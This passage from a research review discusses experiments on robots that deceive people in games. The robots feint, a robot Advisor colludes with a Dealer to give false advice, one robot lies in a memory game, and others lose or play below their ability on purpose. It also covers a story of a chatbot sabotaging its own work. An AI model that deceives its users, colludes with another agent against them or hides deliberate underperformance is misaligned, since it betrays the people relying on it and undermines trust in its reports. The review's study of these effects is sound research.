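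Being suspicious in general doesn't seem to help nearly as much as having seen the trick. Chen and colleagues told half their participants that the paths were meant to deceive them and expected this group to do better, but the warning made no consistent difference. Perhaps people who know that a path may be misleading still can't tell how, especially when there are several possible goals.

A warning might even make people suspect honest movement. In *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (2021), Liu, Yang and colleagues told 69 people that a simulated agent might try to hide its destination, then showed them honest and deceptive paths on maps with three or five possible destinations. Early in each path, participants on average thought a wrong destination more likely than the true one, even when the agent was going there directly. Liu and colleagues suggest that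 the participants expected a trick, which would be a false alarm in signal detection theory, but guessing may also explain the result. The measure compares the true destination with the wrong one rated most likely, so someone who picks at random will usually seem to have been misled. After a quarter of the path, the participants' accuracy was close to chance. The study also had no unwarned group for comparison.

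The ambiguous path may not keep working with repetition either. Dragan and colleagues changed the scene in every round, so players had little chance to learn a particular route. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran 400 rounds in which a program watched part of a simulated agent's path, guessed the destination, and then learned from seeing the whole path. An agent that followed a largely fixed ambiguous path did well at first, because the program had trained only on honest paths, but it became steadily easier to predict. An agent that adjusted its path after each round also did worse over time, because it was always responding to what the program had known a round earlier. The most successful agent anticipated how the program would learn and kept varying its routes.

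No people took part in that simulation, and a player of a short game gets far fewer than 400 rounds of practice. But it suggests that players learn the robot's pattern, whether that is a bold feint or a careful path down the middle. A robot has to adapt to the player to keep deceiving them.

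## Mobile robots that feint during play

In the bottle game, the arm made one movement per round, and the player only had to guess where it would end. The movements of a robot that drives around a room are harder to interpret, because it changes direction many times in a game, often when it is not feinting, and the player has her own job to do while she watches it.

De Oliveira, Donadoni and colleagues (2021), in *Deceptive actions to improve the attribution of rationality to playing robotic agents*, had 78 people play a game of this kind in an area four metres square, with a metre-high tower in each corner. The robot, which is slightly taller than the towers, tries to knock one over before the player captures all four. The player captures a tower by pressing a button on it for ten seconds in total. One of the tower's four lamps lights for every 2.5 seconds of pressing, and the tower is safe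 once all four are on.

The player can leave a tower half captured and return later without losing her progress. She often has to leave, because the robot can switch to another tower at any time. The robot can't attack a captured tower or the one whose button she is pressing. Its program also stops it from running into people, so she can defend a tower by standing in the way. If any tower falls, she loses, even if she knocked it over herself. A typical game lasted about 90 seconds.

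### How the robot decided when to feint

The program scored each tower by subtracting the robot's distance to it from the player's. A high score meant the robot could get there well before her. The plain version of the robot drove towards the tower with the highest score and kept updating the scores as it and the player moved.

The other two versions sometimes feinted. Their program repeatedly estimated what each side would gain from every combination of moves and calculated two numbers from the estimates. Interdependence measures how much each side's result depends on what the other does. Correspondence measures how far their interests agree, and it is negative when they conflict. The robot feinted when interdependence was above 0.6 and correspondence was below −0.6. The researchers found these thresholds by trial. The paper presumably swaps the ranges of the two numbers, because the robot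 could never feint under the ranges it gives. The conditions make sense, because a robot whose opponent is too far away to defend a tower can knock the tower over without feinting.

To feint, the robot needed a false target and a real one. Suppose it is 2.2 metres from both tower A and tower B, while the player is 3.2 metres from A and 4.2 metres from B. A scores 1, B scores 2, and the other two towers score less. The plain robot would go straight for B. The feinting robot takes its two best towers and estimates which one the player would rather defend by adding 1 divided by its own distance to 1 divided by the player's. This gives 0.77 for A and 0.69 for B, so the robot pretends to attack A and then goes for B. If the player believes the feint, she runs to A and leaves B open.

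The researchers programmed the feint in two ways. In the static version, the program planned the whole path, and the robot followed it at a constant speed. The robot either drove up the middle between the two towers and turned late, as in the ambiguous path from the previous experiments, or headed for the false target first, as in the exaggerating path. In the dynamic version, the program planned only the point where the robot would reveal its real target. The robot steered smoothly to that point, then turned sharply and accelerated.

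Neither version learned anything about the player, which de Oliveira and colleagues list as a limitation of the study. "Dynamic" refers only to how the robot moved.

### What the tower players reported

The participants were students and visitors to a science fair, and 26 of them played against each version. Nobody told them that the robot might feint, although some may have watched earlier games. Afterwards they rated on a five-point scale how strongly they agreed with the statements "The robot did some feints", "The robot wanted to win" and "I had fun".

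The researchers tested the whole spread of answers, not just the share who agreed. They also report an effect size, Freeman's theta, which averages the differences between each pair of groups. Because the two feinting groups hardly differed, theta can be used to estimate the difference between the feinting robots and the plain one. The last column below shows how often a randomly chosen player of a feinting robot would agree more strongly than a randomly chosen player of the plain robot, counting ties as half. If the feints made no difference, this figure would be 50%.

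| Statement | Theta | Feinting robot's player agrees more strongly |
|---|---|---|
| The robot did some feints | 0.51 | about 87% |
| The robot wanted to win | 0.24 | about 67% |
| I had fun | 0.22 | about 66% |

All three differences were statistically significant. The first was large, equivalent to a d′ of about 1.6, which is close to the figure for people who described the cheating NAO as an agent.

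Players told the versions apart fairly well, which is more impressive because the plain robot could easily seem to be feinting. It changed course whenever the player's position made another tower more attractive. Someone who had run to defend the first tower could easily take this for a feint, though the robot had really been heading there.

The other two differences are harder to interpret because the versions differed in difficulty. Most people beat the plain robot, most lost to the dynamic one, and the static one won about half its games. A robot that loses most of its games may seem not to care about winning, and an easy game may be less fun. De Oliveira and colleagues suggest that some players found the plain robot too weak. The extra fun could therefore have come from a closer contest, which a faster robot that never feinted might also have provided.

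But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, since players enjoyed the static and dynamic versions about equally despite losing far more often to the dynamic one. Among people who faced a feinting robot, those who recognised the feints also tended to report more fun. People who faced the plain robot tended to say they would have enjoyed the game more with feints. They also found it easier to tell what the robot was about to do. These patterns fit the idea that feints are enjoyable, although someone in a good mood might agree more readily with every statement.

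The paper appears to have swapped two p-values in its comparison of the two feinting versions. It reports that players who faced the static robot agreed significantly more than those who faced the plain one that the robot wanted to win (p = 0.048), while the dynamic robot narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). But the test statistic was 2.09 for the static robot and 2.41 for the dynamic one, and a larger statistic should give a smaller p-value. Recalculating confirms the swap, which undermines the researchers' suggestion that the static feint had a slight advantage here. The static and dynamic groups did not differ significantly on any of the three statements.

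### Choosing the next feint

Each visitor to the science fair met the robot for a minute and a half, whereas Ayub, Morales and Banerjee (2019), in *An Adaptive Markov Process for Robot Deception*, studied whether a robot could keep misleading the same person for 20 rounds. Their simulated robot drove to one of two targets on a screen. Viewers used the arrow keys to slide a marker towards the target they expected it to reach, and could move the marker at any point in the journey. This is a better measure of whether people noticed the deception in time than a single guess at the halfway point, which would be right half the time by chance.

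The main measure is the marker's average distance from the true target, on a scale where 0 is the true target and 1 is the wrong one. Someone who holds the marker at the wrong target for 60% of the journey and then moves it to the true one scores 0.6. Ayub and colleagues call this measure accuracy, but higher scores mean more error. A second measure records how much people moved the marker back and forth, giving more weight to late changes of mind.

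The first study tested what happens when the deception is fixed. Thirty-five people saw the exaggerating, switching and ambiguous paths five times each. On the first showing, the average error was 0.75 for exaggerating, 0.66 for switching and 0.60 for ambiguous. By the fifth showing, error had fallen significantly for all three.

To prevent this learning, the researchers added the straight path as a fourth option and had the program vary its choice. They also made a second version of each deceptive path, in which the robot swung back to the other target at the last moment. They describe the program as a variation on a Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions step by step from the current state. A standard Markov decision process assigns a reward to each outcome, and the program chooses actions that maximize the reward. The researchers' program instead records which paths it has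 used and makes the recent ones less likely, without using rewards or the viewer's guesses.

The program starts with a 25% chance of choosing each of the four paths. When it uses a path, it takes away half of that path's starting chance and divides it among the paths it has used less. Once it has used all four, it resets the chances. The table shows one possible sequence.

| | Exaggerating | Switching | Ambiguous | Straight |
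|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After an exaggerating path | 12.5% | 29.2% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| After a switching path | 12.5% | 12.5% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| After an ambiguous path | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| After a straight path | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The program halves a path's chance of being chosen after each use, as a compromise between two extremes. If the chance didn't drop, the program would choose purely at random. If it dropped to zero, each path would appear exactly once in every four rounds, and people might spot the pattern. The paper has these two extremes the wrong way round.

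Ayub and colleagues justify the compromise by entropy, which here measures how evenly the program has used the four paths and can't exceed 2. In 100 simulated rounds, it was 1.89 for purely random choice and 1.998 for their program. But using the paths evenly doesn't make the next one hard to predict. After the third round in the table, a viewer who had kept count could guess the straight path and be right 62.5% of the time, whereas no guess about the random program would be right more than 25% of the time. The adaptive program should therefore do better than random choice only against people who don't keep count.

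The participants apparently didn't notice the robot's deception. Thirty people watched the adaptive program for 20 rounds, and another 30 watched the random one. The adaptive group made significantly more errors in every round from the fifth on. The random program repeats its last path a quarter of the time, so its viewers had more chances to recognise a path they had just seen. The two programs are identical in the first round, but the difference between the groups was already close to significant then (p = 0.07). The researchers ran the groups as separate studies, so part of the later difference might come from differences between the participants.

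Esposito and colleagues summarise this result as dynamic strategies beating static ones, but the random robot varied its feints too. Another 35 people watched the fixed feints five times each, and the error clearly fell.

The adaptive group's average error was 0.57 in the first round and stayed between 0.47 and 0.54 after that. Someone who left the marker in the middle would score 0.5, so by then the robot was, on average, keeping people from knowing where it was going rather than creating a false belief.

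Feinting also made people doubt honest movement. In practice rounds before the game, the average error on the straight path was 0.1. When the same path appeared among the feints, the error rose to 0.5. Viewers had learned that a robot heading straight for a target might turn away, so they raised false alarms, doubting the robot even when it kept going straight.

After the 20 rounds, the adaptive group rated the robot on a scale from 1 to 7, with averages of 6.08 for entertainment, 6.81 for intelligence, 4.81 for deception and 2.25 for trust. These averages are impossible if 30 people each picked a whole number, so either the scale allowed values in between or there is an error. The researchers report no such ratings from the random group, so it's unknown whether the adaptive robot seemed cleverer or less trustworthy than one that chose at random.

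They also asked whether the robot's movement was intentional, and everyone said yes. That is more agreement than in the bottle game, where some players blamed the arm's mechanics. This robot was simulated, so it had no joints that could cause an accidental movement, which may explain some of the difference. But driving to a target is intentional even without a trick, so the answers don't show that people thought the robot meant to mislead them.

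### A robot that holds back the ice cream

Kim and colleagues recruited 91 people for their experiment with the ice cream arm but lost one person's data to an equipment failure. The model cone sat at the end of a 55-centimetre rod, so a small turn of the arm's wrist moved it a long way. A sensor tracked the participant's hand, and the program predicted the hand's position 0.15 seconds ahead so that the cone could dodge in time.

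The arm performed five tricks in a fixed order. It hopped the cone from side to side, twisted it away from the person's hand, swept it off in a large arc, circled it to keep it opposite the hand, and waved it out of reach. Then it held out the cone for the person to take. The tricks were half as long as the standard version for some participants and twice as long for others.

The table shows how ratings after the tricks differed from ratings after a plain handover, in standard deviations calculated as for the bottle game.

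| Rating | Direction after the tricks | Size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Participant's own competence | Down | 1.24 |
| Challenge | Up | 1.11 |
| Robot is deceptive | Up | 1.01 |
| Reliability | Down | 0.98 |
| Perceived safety | Down | 0.98 |
| Pleasure | Up | 0.89 |
| Engagement | Up | 0.84 |
| Transparency | Down | 0.73 |
| Benevolence | Down | 0.60 |
| Ethics | Down | 0.41 |
| Robot's competence | Up | 0.25 |

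The experiment gives the clearest evidence of a trade-off between enjoyment and trust, because the same people rated both handovers and the changes were large. The length of the tricks did not significantly affect any of these ratings. People who managed to take the cone during the trick session felt no safer than those who didn't, which suggests that annoyance at missing the cone was not why people felt less safe. Customers may be willing to pay more after longer teasing. In the group with the longest tricks, people would have paid about $9.87 for an ice cream after the tricks and $4.59 after the plain handover. The other two groups showed no significant difference, and the amounts varied so much that Kim and colleagues advise caution.

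The arm plays its tricks openly, whereas Terada and Ito's slow robot hides what it is doing. Anyone who reaches for a cone and sees it fly off in a large arc can tell that this is not a normal handover, and the joke depends on her noticing. But people may not all call it deception. If the changes in individual ratings follow a bell curve, about one person in six rated the arm no more deceptive after the tricks than after the plain handover.

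When the arm first offers the cone and pulls it back, the customer falsely believes she can take it. After a trick or two she knows better, and the cone still gets away because it is quick. Most of the routine is therefore closer to a game of catch than to deception. The circling trick is an exception, since people tend to chase the cone around the circle even though reaching straight for it would work better.

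### Recognising a feint and feeling deceived

A player who sees through a feint and blocks the robot in time can agree that "The robot did some feints" but reject Terada and Ito's statement, "You were outwitted by the robot." The tower players' ratings of the first statement therefore don't distinguish players who noticed a feint in time from those who noticed afterwards. The static robot abandoned a feint if the player blocked it for too long, so a count of abandoned feints could have given a rough idea of how often players saw through one, but De Oliveira and colleagues don't report that count.

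The researchers wanted the player to discover the robot's real target as late as possible and then realise that it had tricked her, so that she would see an intention behind the trick. They argue that nobody will blame the robot for this, because players of physical games from soccer to boxing expect feints. They consider cheating unacceptable, and say that players would reject a robot like Nico, which cheated at rock-paper-scissors, for the same reason they would exclude a person who cheats.

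That seems right about the rules, but they didn't ask players about trust or blame. The other experiments suggest that trust falls even when the robot breaks no rule. Whether this is a drawback of deception depends on what people mean by trust. A player can stop trusting the robot's next movement, or stop believing that it plays fair and means well. Losing the first kind of trust is just learning how the opponent plays. Viewers of Ayub and colleagues' simulation could only judge whether to trust the robot's next movement, so a low rating was correct.

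Kim and colleagues used a questionnaire that partly separates finding the arm unpredictable from thinking it did wrong. Ratings of reliability, which is closer to the first, fell by about one standard deviation, while ratings of ethics, which is closer to the second, fell by 0.41, so people seem to have found the arm more unpredictable than unethical. But benevolence fell by 0.60, so some of them probably did take the teasing personally. They had come for a handover, not a contest, and nobody had told them that teasing was part of it. A good test would be to tell half the participants about the street vendors beforehand. If those participants treated the tricks as moves in a game, their ratings of ethics and benevolence should fall less, while reliability should fall just as much.

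In practice, it matters more whether the distrust spreads to other tasks. Kim and colleagues think such a loss of trust would probably be unacceptable in healthcare or industrial work, and recommend playful deception mainly for entertainment, hospitality and shops. But the same robot might feint in a game and later deliver someone's medicine. None of the three experiments had people rely on the robot after the game, so they can't show whether players who have learned to doubt its feints would also doubt it in other tasks.

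## Robots that give players false advice

Players expect an opponent to mislead them if it can, but an adviser is supposed to be on their side. When its advice turns out to be wrong, they have to decide whether it made a mistake or was working against them. In *Scammed By Robots* (2025), Heimann Saadon, Megidish and Erel tested which explanation people believe after a robot's bad advice makes them lose everything they have won. They also asked whether the experience changes how people feel about robots in general, a question the experiments with feinting robots left open.

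### The Dealer and the Advisor

The experiment took place at Reichman University in Israel. Each participant sat at a table with two robots that looked like desk lamps and couldn't speak. They played Find the Lady, in which the player has to find an ace among three shuffled, face-down cards. The cards appeared on a tablet, and the stakes were chocolate coins.

The player started with two coins and bet one in each round. One robot, the Dealer, swung from side to side while the tablet showed the cards moving. The other, the Advisor, leaned towards the tablet, pressed one of three buttons to recommend a card and turned to face the player, who could ignore the advice. If she found the ace, she won a coin, the Advisor bobbed up and down as if pleased, and the Dealer sank as if disappointed. A researcher outside the room controlled both robots.

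For the first nine rounds, the Advisor always pointed to the ace. A player who followed it every time had 11 coins going into the tenth round, which was double or nothing. In that round, the Advisor pointed 24 of the 48 participants to the wrong card. They lost everything, and the two robots turned towards each other and bobbed up and down together. For the other 24, the control group, the Advisor was right again and the player won. Everybody received ten chocolate coins at the end.

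Only one player in each group tested the Advisor's recommendation, presumably by choosing a different card. So at least 23 of the 24 players in the first group must have followed the false advice, and there is little sign that anyone noticed the deception in time.

### What the players said afterwards

Heimann Saadon and colleagues asked players open questions, such as what they thought of the robots. The researchers did not ask directly about collusion, because that might have suggested the idea to players who thought the Advisor had made an error. The table shows how many players raised each subject and what they said.

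| Subject | False advice (24 players) | Control group (24 players) |
|---|---|---|
| Why the Advisor acted as it did | 16 said it schemed with the Dealer, 2 said it made a mistake | Nobody raised this |
| Whose side the Advisor was on | 14 the Dealer's, 4 the player's | 3 against the player, 10 the player's |
| Robots in general | 15 negative, 5 positive | 1 negative, 21 positive |

Two thirds of the 24 players who received false advice described a deliberate scheme without prompting. With so few people, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to 82%. The paper mentions nobody who blamed bad luck, and six players didn't discuss the robots' intentions. None of the published quotations blames a programmer; players said "they" had set them up, or "he" had cheated.

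Nobody in the control group accused the robots of scheming, but these players had won every round in which they followed the advice, so they had no reason for suspicion. The result therefore doesn't establish a false alarm rate of zero. To find out whether people can tell a scheme from an honest mistake, the researchers would have needed a group in which the Advisor gave wrong advice by accident and the player still lost her coins.

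The celebration also makes the interviews harder to interpret. The Advisor had bobbed up and down after every win, but in the last round it did so after a loss, and it turned to the Dealer to celebrate with it. One player complained that the robots "were celebrating together, that I lost". Such a celebration is much stronger evidence of disloyalty than a wrong card. If the Advisor had sunk to show disappointment, as it was programmed to do when a player ignored its advice and lost, more players might have decided that it had made a mistake.

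Find the Lady is also a well-known street swindle, in which the dealer often has an accomplice who pretends to help the victim. Some players may have known this, and the game alone could have made them think of a scheme.

The ratings only partly support the interviews. Players dragged three circles on a screen to show how close they felt the robots were to each other and to the player. Those who had received false advice placed the two robots closer together and rated the Advisor as less warm and less competent. Heimann Saadon and colleagues report p = 0.05 for both closeness and warmth, but the published test statistics give about 0.06 and 0.08 on the usual two-sided test. The difference in competence ratings, about 0.6 standard deviations, does meet the 5% threshold.

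That fall is surprising if most players believed the scheme was real, since a robot that swindles people successfully would seem to be good at something. People who watched a robot cheat at *Battleship* rated it as more intelligent. Heimann Saadon and colleagues suggest that players felt too betrayed to credit the Advisor with any ability. Players may also have rated only how well it did its official job of giving advice.

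### Trusting the adviser's skill and its loyalty

Like Terada and Ito's trick, this one uses early rounds to create an expectation and a later round to exploit it. The Advisor's nine correct recommendations led players to follow the tenth, when they had the most to lose.

The slow robot's opponent had a false belief about its ability, whereas the Advisor's player correctly believed that it could find the ace. The chance of picking the right card out of three nine times in a row by luck is about 1 in 20,000. She was wrong to think that the Advisor would keep using this ability to help her.

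Nine correct recommendations are good evidence that the Advisor was skilled but hardly any evidence that it was loyal, because a disloyal adviser waiting for the double-or-nothing round would have given them too. The Advisor also cheered for the player after each win, but a robot that meant to betray her could do the same. Most players probably didn't consider whether the Advisor was loyal until the last round, because they had no reason to think it could take sides.

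A wrong card is also weaker evidence of deception than a fast chant. The chant disproves the belief that the robot is slow, but a loyal adviser can give a wrong card by mistake. One player said that "it was their plan all along", so she now saw the nine honest rounds as part of the trick. But she could have concluded from the same rounds that a reliable adviser had made a mistake.

### Wrong suggestions in a memory game

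Alessandra Rossi and Silvia Rossi had a robot give players bad advice when no rival stood to benefit. Rossi, Esposito and colleagues (2023) describe the experiment in *ERROR*. At the University of Naples Federico II, 37 people played a card-matching memory game. The robot kept track of the cards the player had turned over and suggested where to look next. It always tried to help 20 of the players, but it deliberately gave the other 17 wrong suggestions 20% of the time. The researchers kept the share of wrong suggestions this low because people would never have trusted a robot that was always wrong.

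The more wrong suggestions people received, the less often they accepted the robot's advice. People in the deceptive group also rated the robot about 0.9 standard deviations less reliable and were about 0.7 standard deviations less confident that it would succeed at something it hadn't tried before.

All three measures concern whether the robot is good at its job. Someone who thought it had a poor memory would also stop taking its advice and call it unreliable, so the loss of trust doesn't show that anyone felt deceived. Rossi and colleagues say that not all participants recognised the robot's intention to deceive them, but they give no number, so anywhere from one to 16 of the 17 could have missed it.

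It's hard to see how the players could have recognised the deception. Esposito and colleagues classify these lies as benefiting neither the robot nor the player, so there was no motive for players to discover. A robot that forgets a fifth of the cards and one that lies about a fifth of them could make the same suggestions. Forgetting is also the most natural explanation in a memory game.

The Advisor was right in nine rounds out of ten, a better record than the memory robot's, yet two thirds of its players said it had schemed against them. People's suspicion of deceit therefore can't depend mainly on how often a robot gives bad advice.

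The Naples group later compared false statements about the world, such as bad advice, with two ways a robot can mislead people about itself: misrepresenting its outward state (superficial state deception) and concealing an inner state. In *It Is the Way You Lie*, a study of 63 participants in an assistive game, Rossi, Falcone and Rossi (2024) found that superficial state deception did the most harm to people's trust and their view of the robot. Perhaps bad advice did less damage because people can put it down to error. But the Advisor at the card table deceived players in two ways, by giving them false information about a card and by concealing whose side it was on.

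### Whether one bad recommendation can reveal a lie

Advice to play the wrong card looks the same whether the robot lied or made a mistake, so the player has to judge by when the robot gave it, who gained from it and how the robot reacted.

She can learn quite a lot from the timing alone. Suppose an honest adviser has the same chance of making an error in every round. Nine correct rounds followed by an error in the tenth are most likely if that chance is 10%, and even then the probability of this sequence is only 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or about 3.9%. An adviser that plans to betray the player when the stakes are highest would produce the sequence every time. The sequence is therefore at least about 26 times as likely with a scheming adviser as with an honest one.

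How much this should change a player's mind depends on what she believed beforehand. A player who thought there was a 1 in 100 chance that the Advisor was a schemer should now put it at about 21%, while one who started at 1 in 10 should put it at about 74%. Two sensible players could therefore see the same wrong card and disagree about whether the robot cheated them. These figures don't include the effect of the celebration, which would make both players more suspicious.

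Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati (2019), in *I Don't Believe You*, kept the harmful act the same and changed only what the robot said about it. Their 82 participants played a shooting game on tablets against a NAO robot. Before the third round, the robot promised not to use a power-up that would freeze the player's spaceship for 15 seconds, but then used it anyway. With some players it exclaimed that it had hit the wrong button, and with others it celebrated. After the round, it either apologised or denied using the power-up.

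In the next round, the players got a power-up. They could use it to freeze the robot's ship, which earned about 58 points on average, or choose another option that earned about 90. Of those who had heard the robot celebrate, 45% froze its ship, compared with 21% of those who had heard it say it had pressed the wrong button. The margin of error on this 24-point gap is about 20 percentage points either way, and the two groups' later choices did not differ significantly. Still, the result suggests that what a robot says can affect whether people see the same act as a mistake or a betrayal, at least for a while.

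Sebo and colleagues draw on earlier psychology, which holds that people judge ability mainly by successes and integrity mainly by failures. A mathematician who gets a simple sum wrong is still considered a good mathematician, but a student who cheats once is remembered for it. By this reasoning, nine good recommendations should protect the reputation of an adviser that makes one error, but not of one that betrays the player.

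But the players also relied on the robot's account of its own motives, which can be false. A scheming Advisor could act just as disappointed after the wrong card as an honest one. In the shooting game, players who heard the robot say it had pressed the wrong button and then apologise still agreed that it had lied to them, averaging 5.05 out of 7. They may have meant only that it had broken its promise, so agreeing that a robot "lied" doesn't show that a person thinks it acted deliberately.

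When a robot has no apparent motive, people seem to assume its errors are genuine. In *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024), 18 people saw physically assistive robots make errors that the researchers had staged. When asked afterwards whether they had suspected the errors weren't genuine, two said they had thought the researchers caused them on purpose, and another two had thought something was off but hadn't suspected a set-up. The question itself suggested a trick, so the true number may be lower. These people were judging the researchers, not the robots, but the contrast with the card game is large.

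No experiment described here compares a robot that lies with one that makes the same number of honest errors. *Evaluating tRust weaRing Off in Robots*, PRISCA's description of a three-year project that the Naples group began in September 2023, lists distinguishing the effects of deception from those of error among the project's aims. Such an experiment would have to give the two robots different patterns of mistakes so that players could tell the robots apart. For instance, the lying robot might give wrong advice only when a rival stands to gain.

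### Distrust of other robots

After the card game, Heimann Saadon and colleagues measured players' negative attitudes towards robots in general. Players who had received false advice scored higher on all three parts of the questionnaire. The gap was about one standard deviation for interacting with robots and for robots' influence on society, and 0.6 standard deviations for emotions in interactions with robots. One player said that next time she would bear in mind that she "might get played".

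It is less clear that the false advice made attitudes worse. The researchers had balanced the groups beforehand using another questionnaire about robots, so the players probably started out with similar views. But players answered the negative attitudes questionnaire only after the game, so the gap could also be due to good advice improving attitudes in the control group. Some control players said they now trusted robots more.

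Another experiment found this pattern. Hei, Gioumatzidou and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Cross-Agent Trust Transfer*, had people make drawings with a NAO robot that gave advice and a robot arm that carried out the actions. Accurate advice from NAO also raised trust in the arm, while inaccurate advice did not change it. The two results are compatible if people hold one robot's bad advice against other robots only when they see it as a betrayal, or if the card game mostly improved the winners' opinions.

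Stories about wrongdoing by an AI provide better evidence that blame can spread. Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2024), in *The AI Double Standard*, had 720 people read about an assistant at work, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, it followed standard procedure. Readers of the first version thought chatbot assistants in general more likely to act immorally, averaging 3.93 on a scale from 1 to 7, against 2.74 for readers of the second. Ratings of human assistants rose similarly, from 2.67 to 3.49.

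In a second experiment with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and readers judged all AIs and all humans instead of just assistants. The bad act now lowered readers' opinion of AIs in general but not of humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people think AIs are more alike than humans are.

These readers had lost nothing and met no robot, and the story told them that the act was deliberate. No version of the story had the assistant do the same damage by accident. Manoli and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which an algorithm's ordinary failures in welfare decisions lowered people's opinion of other algorithms more than a human's failures lowered their opinion of other humans. So if distrust spreads after a robot gives bad advice, this doesn't show that people thought it had lied.

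Heimann Saadon and colleagues also accept that the change in attitudes may be temporary, because the players answered while still upset about losing. Asking them again a few weeks later would show whether one bad card can affect how people treat the next robot they meet.

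## Robots that lose or hold back on purpose

Terada and Ito's slow robot revealed its deception when it sped up, and the Advisor's players knew something was wrong as soon as they lost their coins. A robot that plays below its ability throughout the game gives people no such sudden clue. The player wins, and few people look for an explanation of their own success. Anyone who recognises this kind of underperformance has to do so from the play itself.

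### A robot that lets the player win

In *Can a Robot Bribe a Human?* (Sandoval, Brandstetter and colleagues, 2016), a NAO robot lost rounds of rock-paper-scissors on purpose as a bribe. The 60 participants each played 20 rounds against the robot and earned 50 cents for every win.

With half of the players, the robot lost on purpose about once every four rounds, changing its gesture to a losing one if it was about to win or tie. In those rounds it also said either "I need your help later", which the researchers call direct speech, or "Enjoy the extra money", which they call indirect. With the other half, it also used direct or indirect speech but never changed its gesture. Each of the four groups had 15 people.

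After the game, the robot asked players to help with another task by describing black-and-white icons to it, one at a time, from a pile of 150. The task was boring on purpose, and players could stop whenever they liked. The researchers counted the icons each player described to measure how far the player returned the favour.

Nearly everyone agreed to help, but the bribe backfired. Players whom the robot had let win described 5.5 icons on average, compared with 10.1 for the others (p = 0.022).

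| | Direct speech | Indirect speech |
|---|---|---|
| Robot lost on purpose | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| Robot played normally | 13.0 | 7.0 |

The bribe cut the help by more than two thirds with direct speech but made no difference with indirect speech. Players in both bribed groups received extra wins, so having more money can't be the whole reason some of them helped less.

The players who heard "I need your help later" from a robot that had just lost a round on purpose may have understood that it was trying to get their help and resented it. Sandoval and colleagues suggest instead that the robot seemed faulty, since other researchers had found that people cooperate less with faulty robots. But the players who heard indirect speech saw the robot change its hand just as often, and they helped as much as players of the normal robot did. With about 15 people in each group, the pattern could also be partly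 due to chance.

### What the players said about it

The robot changed its hand in full view, so it hid only its reason for losing. Of the 30 players it let win, 11 mentioned this in their written comments. With so few people, the share in the wider population could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 54%. In the interview at the end, only three of the 30 brought it up, and they described it as strange behaviour or a malfunction. (The abstract gives 10% as the share who reported the bribe in the questionnaire, but that is the figure for the interview.)

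Many more than 11 players probably saw the hand change, because it happened about five times in each game. Litoiu and colleagues had found that players notice a change of hand less when it goes in their favour. The players also had a reason to keep quiet, since the experimenter paid them only after the interview. Sandoval and colleagues think that some stayed silent to keep the money, and note in support that players knew how many rounds they had won. But the robot announced the winner of every round, so a player could keep count without realising that the robot had let her win some of them.

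The 11 comments show that players can notice the act without understanding it. Five players were confused, including one who wrote, "I don't understand why the robot cheats to let me win". Two were disappointed, two thought the robot was being kind, and two felt they owed it something. The players who called it kind had attributed an intention to the robot, but not the one the researchers had programmed. Another player said the robot's remark about needing help later made it seem able to plan ahead. In their overall feedback, no players connected the lost rounds with the request for help.

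Players also rated the robot on standard scales. Players the robot had let win rated it no more intelligent or human-like than the others did, and the researchers take this as a sign that these players saw no intention in its behaviour. But the scales don't measure whether players saw intention, and a player can think a robot lost on purpose without thinking it clever.

### Mistakes that a beginner can't see

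If the robot had secretly lost rounds on purpose, a player could hardly have detected it from the results alone. An honest opponent loses about 6.7 of 20 rounds by chance, and the robot's schedule would raise this to about 11. A player would win 11 or more rounds against an honest robot about one time in 27, so she could easily attribute her wins to luck.

A robot that deliberately loses a game of skill looks weak rather than unlucky. In *Proposal and Evaluation of System of Dynamic Adapting Method to Player's Skill*, Nakamichi and Ito (2016; Takeshi Ito, not Terada's co-author Akira Ito) tested how well people detect deliberate losing in shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. Shogi programs score each position in points, with zero meaning the sides are level. A normal program picks the move with the best score for itself, while theirs picked the move that brought the score closest to zero.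 When its opponent made a mistake, it usually made one in return.

Five beginners and five experienced players each played two games against this program, two against an ordinary strong program and two against an ordinary weak one. They did not know how the programs differed. They thought aloud and rated each of their opponent's moves as good, bad or neither, and the researchers compared these ratings with a stronger program's analysis.

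The adjusting program made more than twice as many bad moves as either of the others, but the beginners spotted fewer than 5% of them. It was the only program they beat, and they rated it about as strong as themselves.

One game shows how this happened. A beginner had left a valuable piece undefended, and the program could have taken it for nothing. It gave check instead, which lowered its score in the analysis by about 1,600 points. The beginner didn't rate this as a bad move. While thinking aloud, the beginner considered where the king could go but never mentioned the piece that had been in danger. Players who don't notice that they could have lost a piece have no way to tell that the program spared it.

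Players can notice that a program failed to punish their blunder only if they had already seen how to punish it, whereas a piece the program gives away is there on the board to take. This may be why even the experienced players, who won nine games in ten against both the adjusting program and the weak one, spotted a smaller share of the adjusting program's mistakes than of the weak program's. When they called one of the adjusting program's moves bad, they were also wrong more than twice as often as with the weak program.

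The experiment had only ten participants, and it measured whether they recognised a move as bad, not whether they thought the program had played it on purpose. The beginners therefore probably took fewer than 5% of the bad moves to be deliberate, although a player might become suspicious of a whole game without being able to point to any one move.

### Evidence that the robot could do better

Suppose a real beginner blunders on three moves in ten, and a strong player pretending to be a beginner does the same. However many blunders the opponent sees, they won't help her tell which player she is facing. She needs to see something a real beginner would rarely do.

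Suppose a beginner finds a certain kind of difficult move once in 50 opportunities, while a player pretending to be a beginner carelessly plays it once in ten. The pretender is then five times as likely to play such a move. An opponent who initially saw a 1 in 20 chance of pretence should raise this to about 21% after seeing one such move and 57% after seeing two. But she has to recognize that the move was difficult, and weaker opponents are less likely to do so.

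People often get this evidence from outside the game. *Improvement of Move Naturalness for Playing Good-Quality Games with Middle-Level Players* (Hsueh and Ikeda, 2024) describes how teachers of the board game Go sometimes let their students win, preferably when the student has played well. The student knows the teacher is stronger, so she has good reason to wonder whether the teacher let her win. A person meeting a robot for the first time usually doesn't know how well it plays.

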